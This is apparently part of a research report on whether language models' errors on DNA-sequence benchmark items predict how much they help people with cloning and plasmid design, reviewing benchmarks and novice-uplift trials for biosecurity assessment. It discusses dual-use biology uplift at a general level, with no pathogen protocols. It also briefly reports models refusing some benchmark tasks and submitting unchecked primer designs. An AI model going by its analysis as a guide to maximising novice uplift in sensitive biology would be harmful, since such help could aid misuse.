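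When the model works as an agent, carrying out a series of steps by itself by running programs and reading their output, whether software gets used depends on the model instead of a human user. An agent that reads a sequence without running code will make the same errors as it does in a test without tools, and one that always runs code will avoid most of them. How often the model uses software is therefore part of its ability.

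An agent also has to get the sequence into the program. If the DNA is in the prompt, the model must write it out again in its code, and a copying error makes the result wrong even if the rest of the code is correct. Copying is easier than reversing because the tokens can stay the same, but errors are still likely in a long sequence. If a model copied each letter with 99.9% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would copy a 3,000-letter sequence correctly only about 5% of the time. An agent that opens the sequence as a file avoids this problem because the program reads the letters directly.

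For an agent, the relevant evidence is its score on a test that lets it use code execution, search or specialist programs.

### LAB-Bench and LABBench2

The main public evidence of this kind comes from LABBench2. Its predecessor, LAB-Bench, appeared in 2024, and Laurent and colleagues describe it as the first benchmark for AI systems in practical biology research. It covered searching the literature and databases, reading figures and tables, troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and working with sequences. The questions were multiple choice to simplify grading, and the prompt always included the DNA sequence itself to suit the models of the time.

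SeqQA, the sequence part of LAB-Bench, consisted of formulaic tasks, but Laurent and colleagues say it was very difficult at first because many of them benefited from specialised tools, such as DNA-editing software. By their account, a low score on the original SeqQA partly reflected the model's lack of such tools, which fits the software argument well. Models have since come close to the maximum score, or exceeded human performance, on several parts of LAB-Bench.

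LABBench2 has more than 1,900 tasks in the same broad areas and requires models to write their own answers. On comparable groups of tasks, accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model. Its sequence part, SeqQA2, contains the 400 questions described earlier, which cover 20 types of task. These include calculating GC content, designing primers, identifying the amino acid at a given position, scoring how well two sequences align, and calculating how fast an enzyme acts.

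Each type has its own verifier, a program that checks the answer automatically. The verifier for primer design simulates the copying reaction with the model's primers, which is fairer than comparing them with a single answer key because many different primers can work. Ordinary software can therefore check at least some of the answers that are difficult for models, as in the retry example above.

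Where the type of question allows it, evaluators can print the sequence in the prompt (inline), attach it as a file, or leave the model to find it (retrieval). Laurent and colleagues explain in their announcement that the inline and file versions let evaluators distinguish a model that cannot find a sequence from one that cannot work with it.

### What tools did to the scores

Laurent and colleagues tested models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without web search and code execution. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Tools substantially raised scores on SeqQA2 and narrowed the differences between models, so Laurent and colleagues called tools a "great equalizer" for these tasks. The software argument would predict this result, because if a short program can handle most of a task, it should matter less which model writes the program.

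The narrowing did not extend to biology research in general. On the LABBench2 leaderboard from Laurent and colleagues, five models had average scores of 32.5% to 40.4% without tools and 47.1% to 60.9% with them. The gap between the best and worst models grew from about 8 points to about 14, though this comparison is approximate because most of the averages with tools leave out one of the benchmark's 15 parts. Tools seem to reduce the differences between models on tasks that come down to a calculation, and to increase them on tasks where a model has to search, judge and combine sources.

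Some of the improvement may come from more reasoning rather than from tools. The leaderboard runs with tools also used a high reasoning setting, and Runcie and colleagues showed that more reasoning alone can greatly improve a model's counting. Laurent and colleagues only presume that code execution explains the gains on sequence tasks. A clean test would run the same model at the same reasoning setting with and without code execution.

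Results also varied widely by type of question. With the sequence in the prompt, all the models did worst on tasks that require finding or changing a particular stretch of a longer sequence, such as designing primers and identifying amino acids. They did better on tasks that concern a whole sequence, such as assessing its complexity or scoring an alignment. Similarly, Uzan and Pinter found that models were much better at counting a letter in ordinary words than at locating it. Tools especially helped with GC content and enzyme calculations, as the argument implies, since each is simple arithmetic once the model has the right inputs.

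As long as the model had the sequence, the way it was supplied made less difference. Models generally did slightly better when the sequence was in the text of the question than when it was in a file. GPT-5.2 Pro did much worse with files, but only because its programming interface did not accept the necessary file types. The pattern may reverse for very long sequences. On CloningQA, whose tasks require a complete cloning plan, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with tools did better with files, probably because many of the sequences were 3,000 letters or longer.

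When models had to find the sequence themselves, they scored very poorly even with tools. Laurent and colleagues recorded 9.5% for GPT-5.2 without tools on the retrieval version of SeqQA2, and a June 2026 rerun using code from Generality Labs gave 11.5% (standard error 2.3 points). These low scores are unsurprising because a model with no search tool can only try to remember the sequence. The poor results with tools are more informative because finding a gene in a public database is routine for a biologist.

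The combined SeqQA2 scores on the leaderboard are hard to interpret. The leading score was 52.5% (Gemini 3 Pro) in Laurent and colleagues' June 2026 version and 44.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) in the August version. The later version labels its figures as mean scores, so it probably averages runs that the earlier one listed separately. The best models had not become worse. Readers cannot tell from either score whether the model had tools or how it received the sequences.

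Laurent and colleagues say the obvious remedy for models' unreliable handling of exact strings is to give them the same dedicated tools that human experts use. They add that success depends on getting every letter right and also on "using tools correctly", a separate skill that software cannot supply.

### Later models with and without an analysis system

The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) gives a more recent comparison. In Bioinfoysis, several copies of a language model divide up a biological analysis. One plans, one searches for information, one writes and runs code, and one reports the results. Shao and colleagues gave all 400 SeqQA2 questions to four models, first directly and then through Bioinfoysis.

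| Model | Directly | Through Bioinfoysis | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.50% | 71.25% | 7.75 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 35.00% | 67.50% | 32.50 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.50% | 62.50% | 37.00 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 25.25% | 65.25% | 40.00 points |

The gap between the best and worst models shrank from about 38 points to about 9, which supports describing tools as an equalizer. GPT-5.5 working directly did about as well as the three weaker models with the whole system. A low score without tools for one of those three would have badly understated what a person could get from that model with freely available software.

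The comparison has weaknesses. The developers tested their own product, and Bioinfoysis adds planning, searches and written procedures as well as code, so the gains may not come from software alone. Shao and colleagues suggest that some of the improvement came from formatting answers more reliably. Their report also gives a second set of scores, graded differently, in which Kimi-K2.6 got 35.5% when answering directly, and the averages in the abstract match neither set. Still, the system raises scores in both sets and in the abstract's averages, and in the two sets, which list individual models, it helps the weaker ones most.

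No model reached 80% under either form of grading, even though the system could run code for every question. If inexact string handling were the only problem, the scores should have been much closer to 100%. Some remaining errors were in format, such as the wrong units or number of decimal places. In others, the model misunderstood the biological definition or calculated something other than what the question required. The biggest gains came on questions about GC content, the sites where enzymes cut DNA, and primer design. The hardest questions included finding an amino acid in the protein that a stretch of DNA codes for, changing a codon without changing the protein, and designing primers for Gibson assembly, a method that joins pieces of DNA by their overlapping ends.

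Some answers marked wrong may have been right. Shao and colleagues reviewed 91 answers by hand, mostly to design questions with several valid solutions, and judged 63 of them correct. They accepted 14 of 19 sets of ordinary cloning primers but only 1 of 7 sets for Gibson assembly. They were judging their own system and reviewed only answers that automatic grading had set aside, so the 69% acceptance rate does not apply to SeqQA2 as a whole. Of the 28 rejected answers, five included no valid pair of primers, three proposed to copy a stretch that did not cover the whole gene, and two gave placeholders or instructions instead of an answer. A program for reversing or counting letters would not have prevented any of these ten errors.

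### Which failures remain

Ordinary software makes failures on pure string operations irrelevant, provided that the person or agent knows which operation to run, has the right sequence and uses a program. If a model miscounts the Gs and Cs in the fluorescent protein string, or gets one base wrong in its reverse complement, the error is almost no evidence of how useful the model would be to someone with Biopython. The same is true if a model reads OCC correctly but misreads a less familiar spelling of the same molecule, since RDKit would convert both to one form.

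Software does not correct the choice of the wrong operation. Suppose the student needs the reverse complement of the fluorescent protein string for a primer but runs the command for the plain complement. Biopython returns TACCACTCGTTCCCG, the correct output for that command, with no error message. The sequence is useless as a primer because it runs in the wrong direction. A model that cannot explain the difference between the two operations does not help the student here, however good the software is.

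Another experiment by Shao and colleagues suggests how much this kind of knowledge matters. They gave GPT-5.4 written guides to common analyses, covering each method's assumptions, which program to use and what to check, and tested it on BixBench, a set of 205 questions about analysing real biological data. The full system, with 78 guides, answered 79% correctly. The score fell to 60% without the 48 guides specific to bioinformatics, and to 42% with no guides. Shao and colleagues conclude that access to general tools is not enough for many of these questions. The effect is probably smaller outside the test, because they had audited BixBench first and used what they learned to write the guides. BixBench also tests data analysis rather than questions about sequences, so the result supports the general point that knowing how to use software matters, but does not show how large the gap is for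 sequences.

Design failures also still matter, at least in part, because software that rejects a bad primer may leave the person to work out what to change. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* that its specialised biology model improved on GPT-5.4 most clearly in CloningQA, which suggests that better models can help more with complete designs than a general model does.

Failures to find the right sequence or record matter mostly for agents. A biologist can search a public database by gene name, so a model's inability to do so delays that person by a few minutes. An agent working alone may have to stop there. On the 86 database questions in LABBench2, Bioinfoysis raised the average score of four models from about 3% to 28%, with a best result of 37% using GPT-5.5. Some errors came from choosing the wrong record or definition, which are mistakes of understanding. Others came from downloads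 that took too long and programs that failed to start, which better engineering could fix without changing the model.

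## What could the failures reveal about a model's grasp of protocols and designs?

The argument for taking failures on sequence items seriously is also a reconstruction. It starts from the fact that software carries out an operation, but someone still has to choose the operation, give the program the right input, notice when the output is wrong and fit the result into a plan.

When a model writes a wrong primer, it may have gotten one letter wrong, or it may not understand what the primer has to do. Software can fix a wrong letter, but if the model doesn't understand the primer's purpose, a user who relies on the model will probably run the software on the wrong input. A user who can't check the work may not find out until the experiment fails.

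This would make some failures reassuring about weapons risk. A novice who relies on a model for fluency and gets a faulty plan gets little uplift, whatever software they have. But this reasoning holds only if failures on sequence items result from a lack of fluency, or at least tend to accompany it. The best evidence comes from tests that include string work as part of a complete design task and let the model use software.

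### Specifying, executing and checking

A design task has three stages: specifying what to make and which operations will make it, executing those operations, and checking whether the result is right.

OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a harmless cloning reaction that joined a gene for green fluorescent protein to pUC19, a widely used plasmid. Suppose a student planning a similar reaction wants to attach the fluorescent protein to the front of another protein as a label. The fluorescent protein gene ends in GACGAGCTGTACAAGTAA, and the last three letters, TAA, are a stop signal. A primer for the end of the gene has to match the reverse complement, which is TTACTTGTACAGCTCGTC with the stop signal and CTTGTACAGCTCGTC without it.

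Software can write either string without error, but only the second is right for this student. The first contains the stop signal, so the cell would finish the glowing protein and never make the protein the student wanted to label.

| Stage | In the plasmid design | What software contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | Choose a joining method and decide whether to leave out the stop signal | Offers options, but the user has to supply the purpose |
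| Executing | Write the reverse complement, find where enzymes cut, assemble the expected plasmid on screen | Does nearly all of it exactly |
| Checking against the request | Compare the assembled plasmid with the intended one and test whether the primers work as a pair | Does most of it, if someone runs the test |
| Checking against the purpose | Ask whether the intended plasmid would make a labelled protein | Shows the stop signal, if someone thinks to translate the whole stretch |

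Software therefore does most of the executing and much of the checking, but little of the specifying. Pure string operations test almost only executing, whereas the argument from fluency is about specifying and checking.

*BioDesignBench* (Kim and Romero, 2026) offers a way to measure what a model adds to software. It compares four AI agents with fixed software pipelines on 76 protein-design tasks. The pipelines run the same steps in the same order every time. The strongest agents did better than the pipelines, apparently because they could choose and adapt the steps.

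Models may also be getting better at choosing and starting the programs. Specialised biological software generally takes expertise to operate, which Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) describe as a barrier to misuse by nonexperts in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They found that agents could manage initial interactions with such tools, and called for targeted tests of whether agents can produce designs, which is harder than getting a program to run.

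### How errors compound, and what a check changes

Suppose a plan has ten steps that must all be exact, errors are independent, and nobody checks the result. All ten steps will be right 82% of the time if each is right 98% of the time, but only 35% of the time if each is right 90% of the time. A model that does slightly worse on isolated questions may therefore be much less useful for a complete design.

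We can now add one automatic check of the finished design, such as a program that simulates the assembly and compares the plasmid with the intended one. We assume that the check catches every error and that the model restarts from scratch once if the design fails.

| Accuracy of each step | No check | Full check and one new attempt | Software repairs the string steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 97% | 90% |
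| 90% | 35% | 58% | 59% |

The check raises the weaker model's chance of success by 23 percentage points, though it makes no single step more accurate. The student would otherwise take a faulty plan to the bench 65% of the time without knowing it. With the check, the student still has no working design 42% of the time, but finds out before spending days on the experiment.

The last column assumes more limited help. Software corrects every error in the five of the ten steps that involve strings, but the other five steps are choices, such as which joining method to use. A model that makes each choice correctly 90% of the time then produces a working plan 59% of the time, and running the software again cannot raise that figure.

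Real checks also miss some faults. If a check passes one faulty design in five, then at 90% accuracy per step, about 27% of the designs it passes on a single attempt are still faulty. A warning also helps only if the model or the user acts on it. *GeneBench-Pro*, a benchmark of long biological analyses, found that models often spotted a warning sign in the data but failed to change the analysis that depended on it. GPT-5.5 scored 12.0% on the benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.0%.

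### CloningQA

CloningQA, the part of LABBench2 with complete cloning tasks, grew out of an earlier set called CloningScenarios. Its questions described realistic cloning projects, but they were multiple choice, and each asked about one narrow aspect of the project. Models eventually scored higher than humans on CloningScenarios, although Laurent and colleagues caution that the human comparison had weaknesses.

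In the 14 new tasks, the model has to choose or design the DNA and enzymes and list every step. It uses one of three common methods: cutting and rejoining DNA with enzymes, Gibson assembly, or Golden Gate assembly, which uses enzymes that cut just outside the short sequence they recognise. The model writes its plan in a simple formal language that the checking software can read and simulate.

Tools helped on these tasks much as they did on SeqQA2. With tools, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did better when the sequences were in files than when they were in the prompt.

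That last result bears on the argument from fluency because only the delivery of the sequence changed, while the biology and the tools stayed the same. At least some of the failures with the sequence in the prompt were therefore probably copying errors, even though they occurred in a design task.

With only 14 tasks, the set is too small to support many further conclusions. Each task is worth about seven percentage points, and a model with a 50% chance of succeeding at each one would score between 4 and 10 in about 94% of runs.

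### BenchBench-Cloning

*BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger test, removes most of the obstacles that cause the failures according to the software argument. It gave eight current AI systems 65 cloning tasks, with the sequences supplied as files. The systems had Python, Biopython, a primer-design program, and up to two hours per attempt. If inexact string handling were the main problem, scores should have been high.

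GPT-6 Astra did best, with 30.6% (95% confidence interval 23.2% to 38.3%). The other seven scored between 8.6% and 22.2%.

Fifty of the tasks came from real laboratory notebooks. Each one describes a plasmid that a scientist wants and lists the available materials, and the system must write a protocol to make it. The finished plasmids are 2,800 to 15,200 letters long. A simulator runs the protocol, and an attempt passes only if the result is one isolated product that matches the target exactly. Other routes to the same plasmid also count. Astra passed 27% of its attempts.

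The simulator records the first error that blocks each failed attempt. These are the totals for all eight systems, each at its highest reasoning setting:

| First blocking error | Attempts | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Primer design | 2,431 | 70% |
| Final tube did not contain a single product | 594 | 17% |
| No protocol submitted | 186 | 5% |
| A laboratory step failed | 111 | 3% |
| Simulator could not read the protocol | 104 | 3% |
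| Wrong sequence | 24 | 1% |

A wrong sequence caused no more than 7 failures in the roughly 500 attempts by any one system. This somewhat understates sequence errors, because attempts that failed on their primers never reached the final comparison. It is fairer to count only the attempts that seem to have got as far as a single product. Of these, 544 passed and 24, or about 4%, had the wrong sequence, so getting the letters right was a minor problem when the systems had files and software.

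The systems had a large number of primer failures. Sivakumar and colleagues report that they frequently chose primers that matched the correct sequence but would not work in the proposed reaction, which is different from a string error. Two primers might stick to each other, or need conditions too different for one reaction. Each primer could be acceptable by itself, but the system had failed to consider them as a pair.

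This result gives some support to both views. The systems had software that could detect most of these problems, but they submitted the bad primers anyway. They failed to check their work, and better string handling would not fix that. But a person who ran the same primers through an ordinary design program would probably see a warning. Such errors make the model unreliable when it works alone, but they don't make its plan useless to someone who knows which test to run. The high count also depends partly on the routes the systems chose, because routes that copied DNA more often created more chances to fail on primers.

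A model could make other mistakes even if it read every base correctly. Bacteria can add chemical marks to their DNA that stop some enzymes from cutting it, and several plans didn't account for those marks. Other plans used an opened plasmid whose ends could rejoin, but left out the treatment that stops it from closing without the new DNA. Some didn't allow for a gene going in backwards, although its ends fitted both ways. Sivakumar and colleagues say that a molecular biologist would ordinarily anticipate these problems.

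### Correct sequences, wrong experiment

The other 15 tasks in BenchBench-Cloning test specifying more heavily. In each, the model is given a scientific aim and must work out which pieces of DNA would achieve it. One resembles the student's project because it involves putting a fluorescent protein gene into a plasmid from a standard kit. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved it in all five attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 in three and Gemini 3.8 Flash in none.

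In a harder task, a scientist wanted to know which reading frame a cell's protein-making machinery was in after it ran past a stop signal, meaning how it was dividing the genetic letters into threes. The experiment needed five pieces of DNA. In 38 of the 39 sets that the systems submitted, four of the five were correct, and every construction step ran as written. No set included the fifth, a control that would distinguish running past the signal from stopping and starting again. Several systems mentioned in their written answers that the machinery might stop and start again, but did nothing to test for it.

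In another task, two related pieces of DNA each contained an unwanted stretch that bacteria could mistake for the start of a gene. Astra and Sol repaired the first piece in every attempt, but no system ever repaired the second.

These are the clearest failures of fluency in any of the tests. The systems carried out the edits correctly, and Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that failures rarely come from missing basic knowledge. The systems lacked a plan that followed from the purpose of the experiment. No sequence item would detect this, because it specifies which operation to perform.

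The scores on these 15 tasks are less reliable than the simulator's results. On ten of them, GPT-6 Astra graded the written plans, including its own. Of the plans that had passed the automatic checks, it failed 2 of its own 28 and 32 of the other systems' 114, though its own plans may simply have been better. When Claude Mythos 5.1 regraded the work of six systems, it agreed with the reported outcome in about 90% of cases. Some other failures came from incomplete records of how to build a piece, and in some of these the designed sequence was correct.

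### Who catches the mistake

Sivakumar and colleagues write that a failed plan usually reads as complete and well reasoned, with correct edits, plausible primers and a confident justification. Only someone who already knows what the experiment needs can see the mistake. They call current systems "convincing enough to mislead the users most likely to rely on them".

A plan that reads fluently but contains errors is a hazard for honest scientists. The same errors would hinder a novice trying to cause harm, who would waste time and materials on a plan that could not work. A trained biologist, however, would notice and correct many of them, and could gain from a plan that was mostly right. Such errors are therefore much more reassuring about novices than about experts.

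It also depends on nobody checking the model's answers. GPT-6 Astra solved 27% of the 50 protocol tasks on a single attempt, and 72% at least once in ten attempts. Someone who could always recognise a correct answer would get the higher rate, at a cost of about $21 per task.

Repeated attempts still have limits. If Astra had the same 27% chance on every task and its attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in ten attempts 96% of the time. The actual figure is lower because difficulty varied between tasks, and Astra failed all ten attempts on 14 of them. On those tasks, a user could learn from a check that the plan was wrong but would still not have a right one. Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate rose only from 4% with one attempt to 16% with ten.

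The simulator compared each plan with a target the benchmark supplied. A user with a clear target could make a similar comparison with cloning software. But if the user has specified the wrong target, a plan that produces it will still match, as it would for the student who forgot to remove the stop signal.

A model can also score low because it refuses to answer. Gemini 4 Argon refused 104 of its 500 attempts at the protocol tasks. Excluding those refusals raises its pass rate from about 15% to 19%.

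### ABC-Bench

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) found much higher scores on tasks that might seem equally demanding. It tested eight models with tools and compared them with biologists who had a PhD or equivalent experience, at least a year of molecular biology lab work and two years of Python programming. In the fragment-design task, the model must design short pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and that would join into a longer sequence by Gibson assembly. In the liquid-handling task, it must write code that makes a laboratory robot carry out the assembly. Most models that attempted a third task, on DNA-order screening, scored lower on it.

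All the models beat the median expert. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

| Task | Experts' mean | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment design | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Liquid handling | 0.20 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

The comparison favors the models because the experts had to solve each task by writing code, although a biologist would normally design fragments with a dedicated program or by hand. *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, from SecureBio, the research group behind the benchmark, reports that models outpaced the experts most consistently at coding. Some experts also made biological mistakes, such as ruling out suitable overlaps between fragments.

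The median expert score is also easy to beat. For fragment design, the published mean, error and percentiles are consistent with seven of the twelve experts scoring about zero, four scoring about 0.75 and one getting full marks. If so, a model could beat the median expert by scoring only slightly above zero. The top score is also somewhat uncertain, because Claude Opus 4.6, which scored perfectly, refused more than half of the fragment-design questions, and Liu and colleagues excluded those refusals.

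Even so, the models did well, probably because the task specified most of what they had to do. The instructions named the assembly method, and published protocols explain how to use it. In BenchBench-Cloning, a system has to choose a method that suits the materials and foresee how each step affects the next. ABC-Bench also gives credit for each criterion an answer meets, while in BenchBench-Cloning an answer with one bad pair of primers scores zero.

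Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, using OpenAI's o4-mini at its high reasoning setting. A person gave the model the instructions for a commercial assembly kit, photographs of the robot's deck, and the positions and concentrations of the materials. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the code. If the code failed to compile, the person passed on the exact error message, and the model consistently fixed the problem in one revision. Sequencing confirmed that all three runs assembled the DNA correctly.

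The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulated test. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because it did not always check its work in the available simulator during the test. In the laboratory, someone kept running the code until the errors were gone. Passing on an error message takes no knowledge of biology, so a novice could do this kind of checking. The experiment provides little evidence about specifying, because the kit supplied both the DNA and the method.

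### The sequence part of Anthropic's virology tasks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes a rare comparison of string-heavy and protocol work within the same test. The models attempted two long virology tasks, each with a sequence-design part and a laboratory-protocol part, with access to search and specialist biology tools. On the first task, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.55, taking the best of five attempts. On the second, they scored 0.72 and 0.635. Both models improved on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic attributes the gains on the first task primarily to sequence design, and mentions only sequence design in explaining the gains on the second.

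The models already had biology software. If they all had comparable tools, as the description of the tests suggests, the newer models' improvement must have come from something the tools did not do for them, such as choosing what to design or using the programs correctly. This favours the fluency view, because performance on sequence work can then depend on the model even when software handles the strings.

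The evidence is thin, though. Anthropic gives no separate scores for the two parts, so the size of the difference is unknown. Scores on the protocol part may have improved less because the models already did well on it, or because they still did badly. These models are also much less capable than current ones.

### Does success with tools confirm the fluency view?

If a model fails sequence items without tools but completes a plasmid design with them, it was fluent enough to choose the operations, run the software and put the results together, so its earlier failures were not a sign that it lacked fluency. Success with tools therefore weakens the claim that string failures reveal gaps in a model's grasp of designs. But it supports the idea behind that claim, that fluency is what matters, and it makes the model more worrying than its score without tools would suggest.

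Failures with tools are better evidence of gaps in a model's grasp of protocols and designs than failures without them. BenchBench-Cloning shows such gaps in the strongest current systems, even though those systems handle sequences almost perfectly. A model can get every sequence right and still leave out a control that the experiment needs. Since a model can be accurate with strings but weak at design, or the reverse, a score on one is an unreliable guide to the other.

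Performance on sequence items and on design tasks may still be related on average, since better models tend to do better at both. But none of these studies reports whether models that score lower on sequence items also produce worse designs when all have the same tools.

All the results also come from computers, except for the three robot runs. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out that benchmarks such as LAB-Bench do not measure the hands-on skill needed to make a protocol work.

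A more informative test would vary the help a model gets on one design. An evaluator could give it the student's plasmid project with only the purpose stated, then repeat the task with the joining method and target sequence supplied. If the score rose sharply, the model's weakness would be in specifying the design. Letting the model run the simulator before it answers would show how much checking improves its score. If neither change helped and the final plasmid still had wrong letters, the evaluator would have good reason to blame the model's handling of strings.

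## Do scores on these items predict what people achieve with a model's help?

The software argument and the fluency argument are both about what people achieve with a model's help, and tests of models alone can't confirm either. The relevant evidence comes from studies that compare what some people achieve with a model to what others achieve without one.

Three such studies are useful here: a laboratory trial, a set of computer-based tasks, and a planning exercise run by Anthropic. All three used models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models have since replaced them.

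### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran in a Massachusetts laboratory over eight weeks in 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The control group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

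Participants worked alone on five tasks, none of which involved a dangerous pathogen. They had to pipette accurately, grow human cells, assemble plasmids, produce a harmless virus that researchers use to deliver genes, and measure a quantity of RNA. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main outcome was completing all three of the middle tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to models more than doubling it.

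| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling plasmids | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three middle tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The percentages for plasmids, virus and RNA are calculations from the published ratios and differences.

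Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to a model multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model group also got further through the work, with a higher share of people reaching 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Its designers expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the three middle tasks. At the completion rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. A modest benefit from the models seems more likely than none, but a very large one seems unlikely.

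### The plasmid task

The plasmid task comes closest to testing whether a model's trouble with sequences affects the people who use it. Participants received the sequences of two target plasmids and 17 ready-made DNA fragments. They had to choose the right fragments and reagents, join the fragments, grow the result in bacteria and purify it. They succeeded only if both plasmids matched their targets exactly, apart from a few permitted variations.

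Of the five tasks, this was the only task on which the model group had a lower success rate than the control group, with 12 people succeeding compared with 14. From the chat transcripts, Hong and colleagues concluded that participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled to get help with plasmids. The models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. People with models first requested materials sooner than the control group, but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate.

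The researchers had chosen these models partly for their high scores on benchmarks of cloning scenarios, and their pilot work had suggested that 85.5% of people with models would complete the plasmid task. Good scores on cloning questions did not guarantee good help with cloning. One possible reason is that the CloningScenarios questions were multiple choice, and a model can pick the right option without being able to write out the sequence a user needs.

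The results are also weak evidence that exactness was a problem. In the model group, 22 people made at least one plasmid with no more than ten errors, and 12 of them (55%) completed the task, compared with 14 of 18 (78%) in the control group. These numbers are too small to rule out chance, and completing the task also meant making a second plasmid, which could fail for many reasons.

This counts against the software argument, because these novices asked models for sequences instead of relying on software. But the trial doesn't show that the wrong sequences lowered anyone's chance of success. The models also recommended wrong reagents, a gap in knowledge that no sequence program would fix, and the interval for the plasmid task runs from a fall of more than half to a rise of about 70%.

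It is also unclear how much software the participants used. They had to report how closely each plasmid matched its target. This ordinarily takes a sequence-comparison program, and free ones run in a web browser. The researchers compared different kinds of participants only on the cell task, so their results don't show whether people who used sequence software did better on the plasmid task.

Participants could check their work by sending plasmids for sequencing every day. They received the results within 24 hours and had unlimited attempts. Correcting a mistake still required more lab work, whereas in the ABC-Bench robot runs a coding error produced a message that someone could pass back to the model. Most people who succeeded at the plasmid task needed only a couple of attempts, so many of the others may have struggled to produce a plasmid worth checking.

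A repeat of the trial with current models might produce a different result. The systems in BenchBench-Cloning made few sequence errors but many primer errors, so novices using one of them might get accurate sequences but still have a plan that fails.

### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. It reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, so it compares the odds of a right answer, not the percentage of right answers. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, which fits the reported rise from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with models were therefore right about three and a half times as often,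 but still wrong most of the time.

The study had 57 participants. Ten people without scientific backgrounds, with degrees in subjects such as English and film, answered multiple-choice and short written questions, alternating between working with models and without them. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and knew Python, mostly did one long coding task each, with or without models. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those working with models could consult several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

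Some of the tasks did involve sequences. The study used 28 questions from LAB-Bench, which includes SeqQA and cloning scenarios, but Zhang and colleagues report only an overall score for them. If only a few of the 28 were from SeqQA and two people answered each question, a separate SeqQA score would mean little.

The fragment-design task from ABC-Bench is more informative because the exact letters matter throughout. Novices with models averaged 0.778, and those without averaged 0.167. The biologists Liu and colleagues tested averaged 0.33, though the two studies may not have run the task identically.

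Both groups had access to software. The control group couldn't use language models but could otherwise use the internet as usual, and everyone who did the coding tasks knew Python. A control participant could therefore have found Biopython and written the necessary code. The control group still scored much lower, which suggests that free software doesn't help much if you don't know what to do with it. The models apparently helped by explaining the method, writing the code, or both.

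This supports the claim in the software argument that a model is mostly useful for the rest of the task, and the claim in the fluency argument that someone has to know which operations to run. It provides no evidence about whether a model that scored worse on sequence items would have helped less. The size of the gain is also uncertain because only about 15 people attempted each ABC-Bench task.

The benefit depended on what the comparison group already had. On a long virology design exercise, novices with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave all participants a published paper describing the method. If so, the paper had the same effect as the free program in the software argument. This result is less reliable than the others because the participants' instructions accidentally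 left out part of the exercise.

### A model's score and its user's score

The computer-based study also allows a comparison between models alone and novices using them. On LAB-Bench, a model alone scored 60.5%, while novices with models scored 42.2%. The gap was wider on a set of questions about molecular biology techniques, where the model scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, the novices scored higher than the best model, 27.8% to 21.1%.

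A model's score is therefore an unreliable guide to its user's score, even on the same questions. The novices scored about 70% as high as the model on LAB-Bench and about half as high on the molecular biology questions. Part of the gap probably arose because the novices didn't know when to trust an answer. About half of the participants said they were unsure which model to believe, and 83% tried to verify at least some of the models' output. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

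Deferring to a model helps only when the model is usually right. In the laboratory trial, a participant who accepted a wrong sequence without checking it would have lost days of work. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. They also found no sign that people who used the models more did better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

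### Anthropic's planning trial

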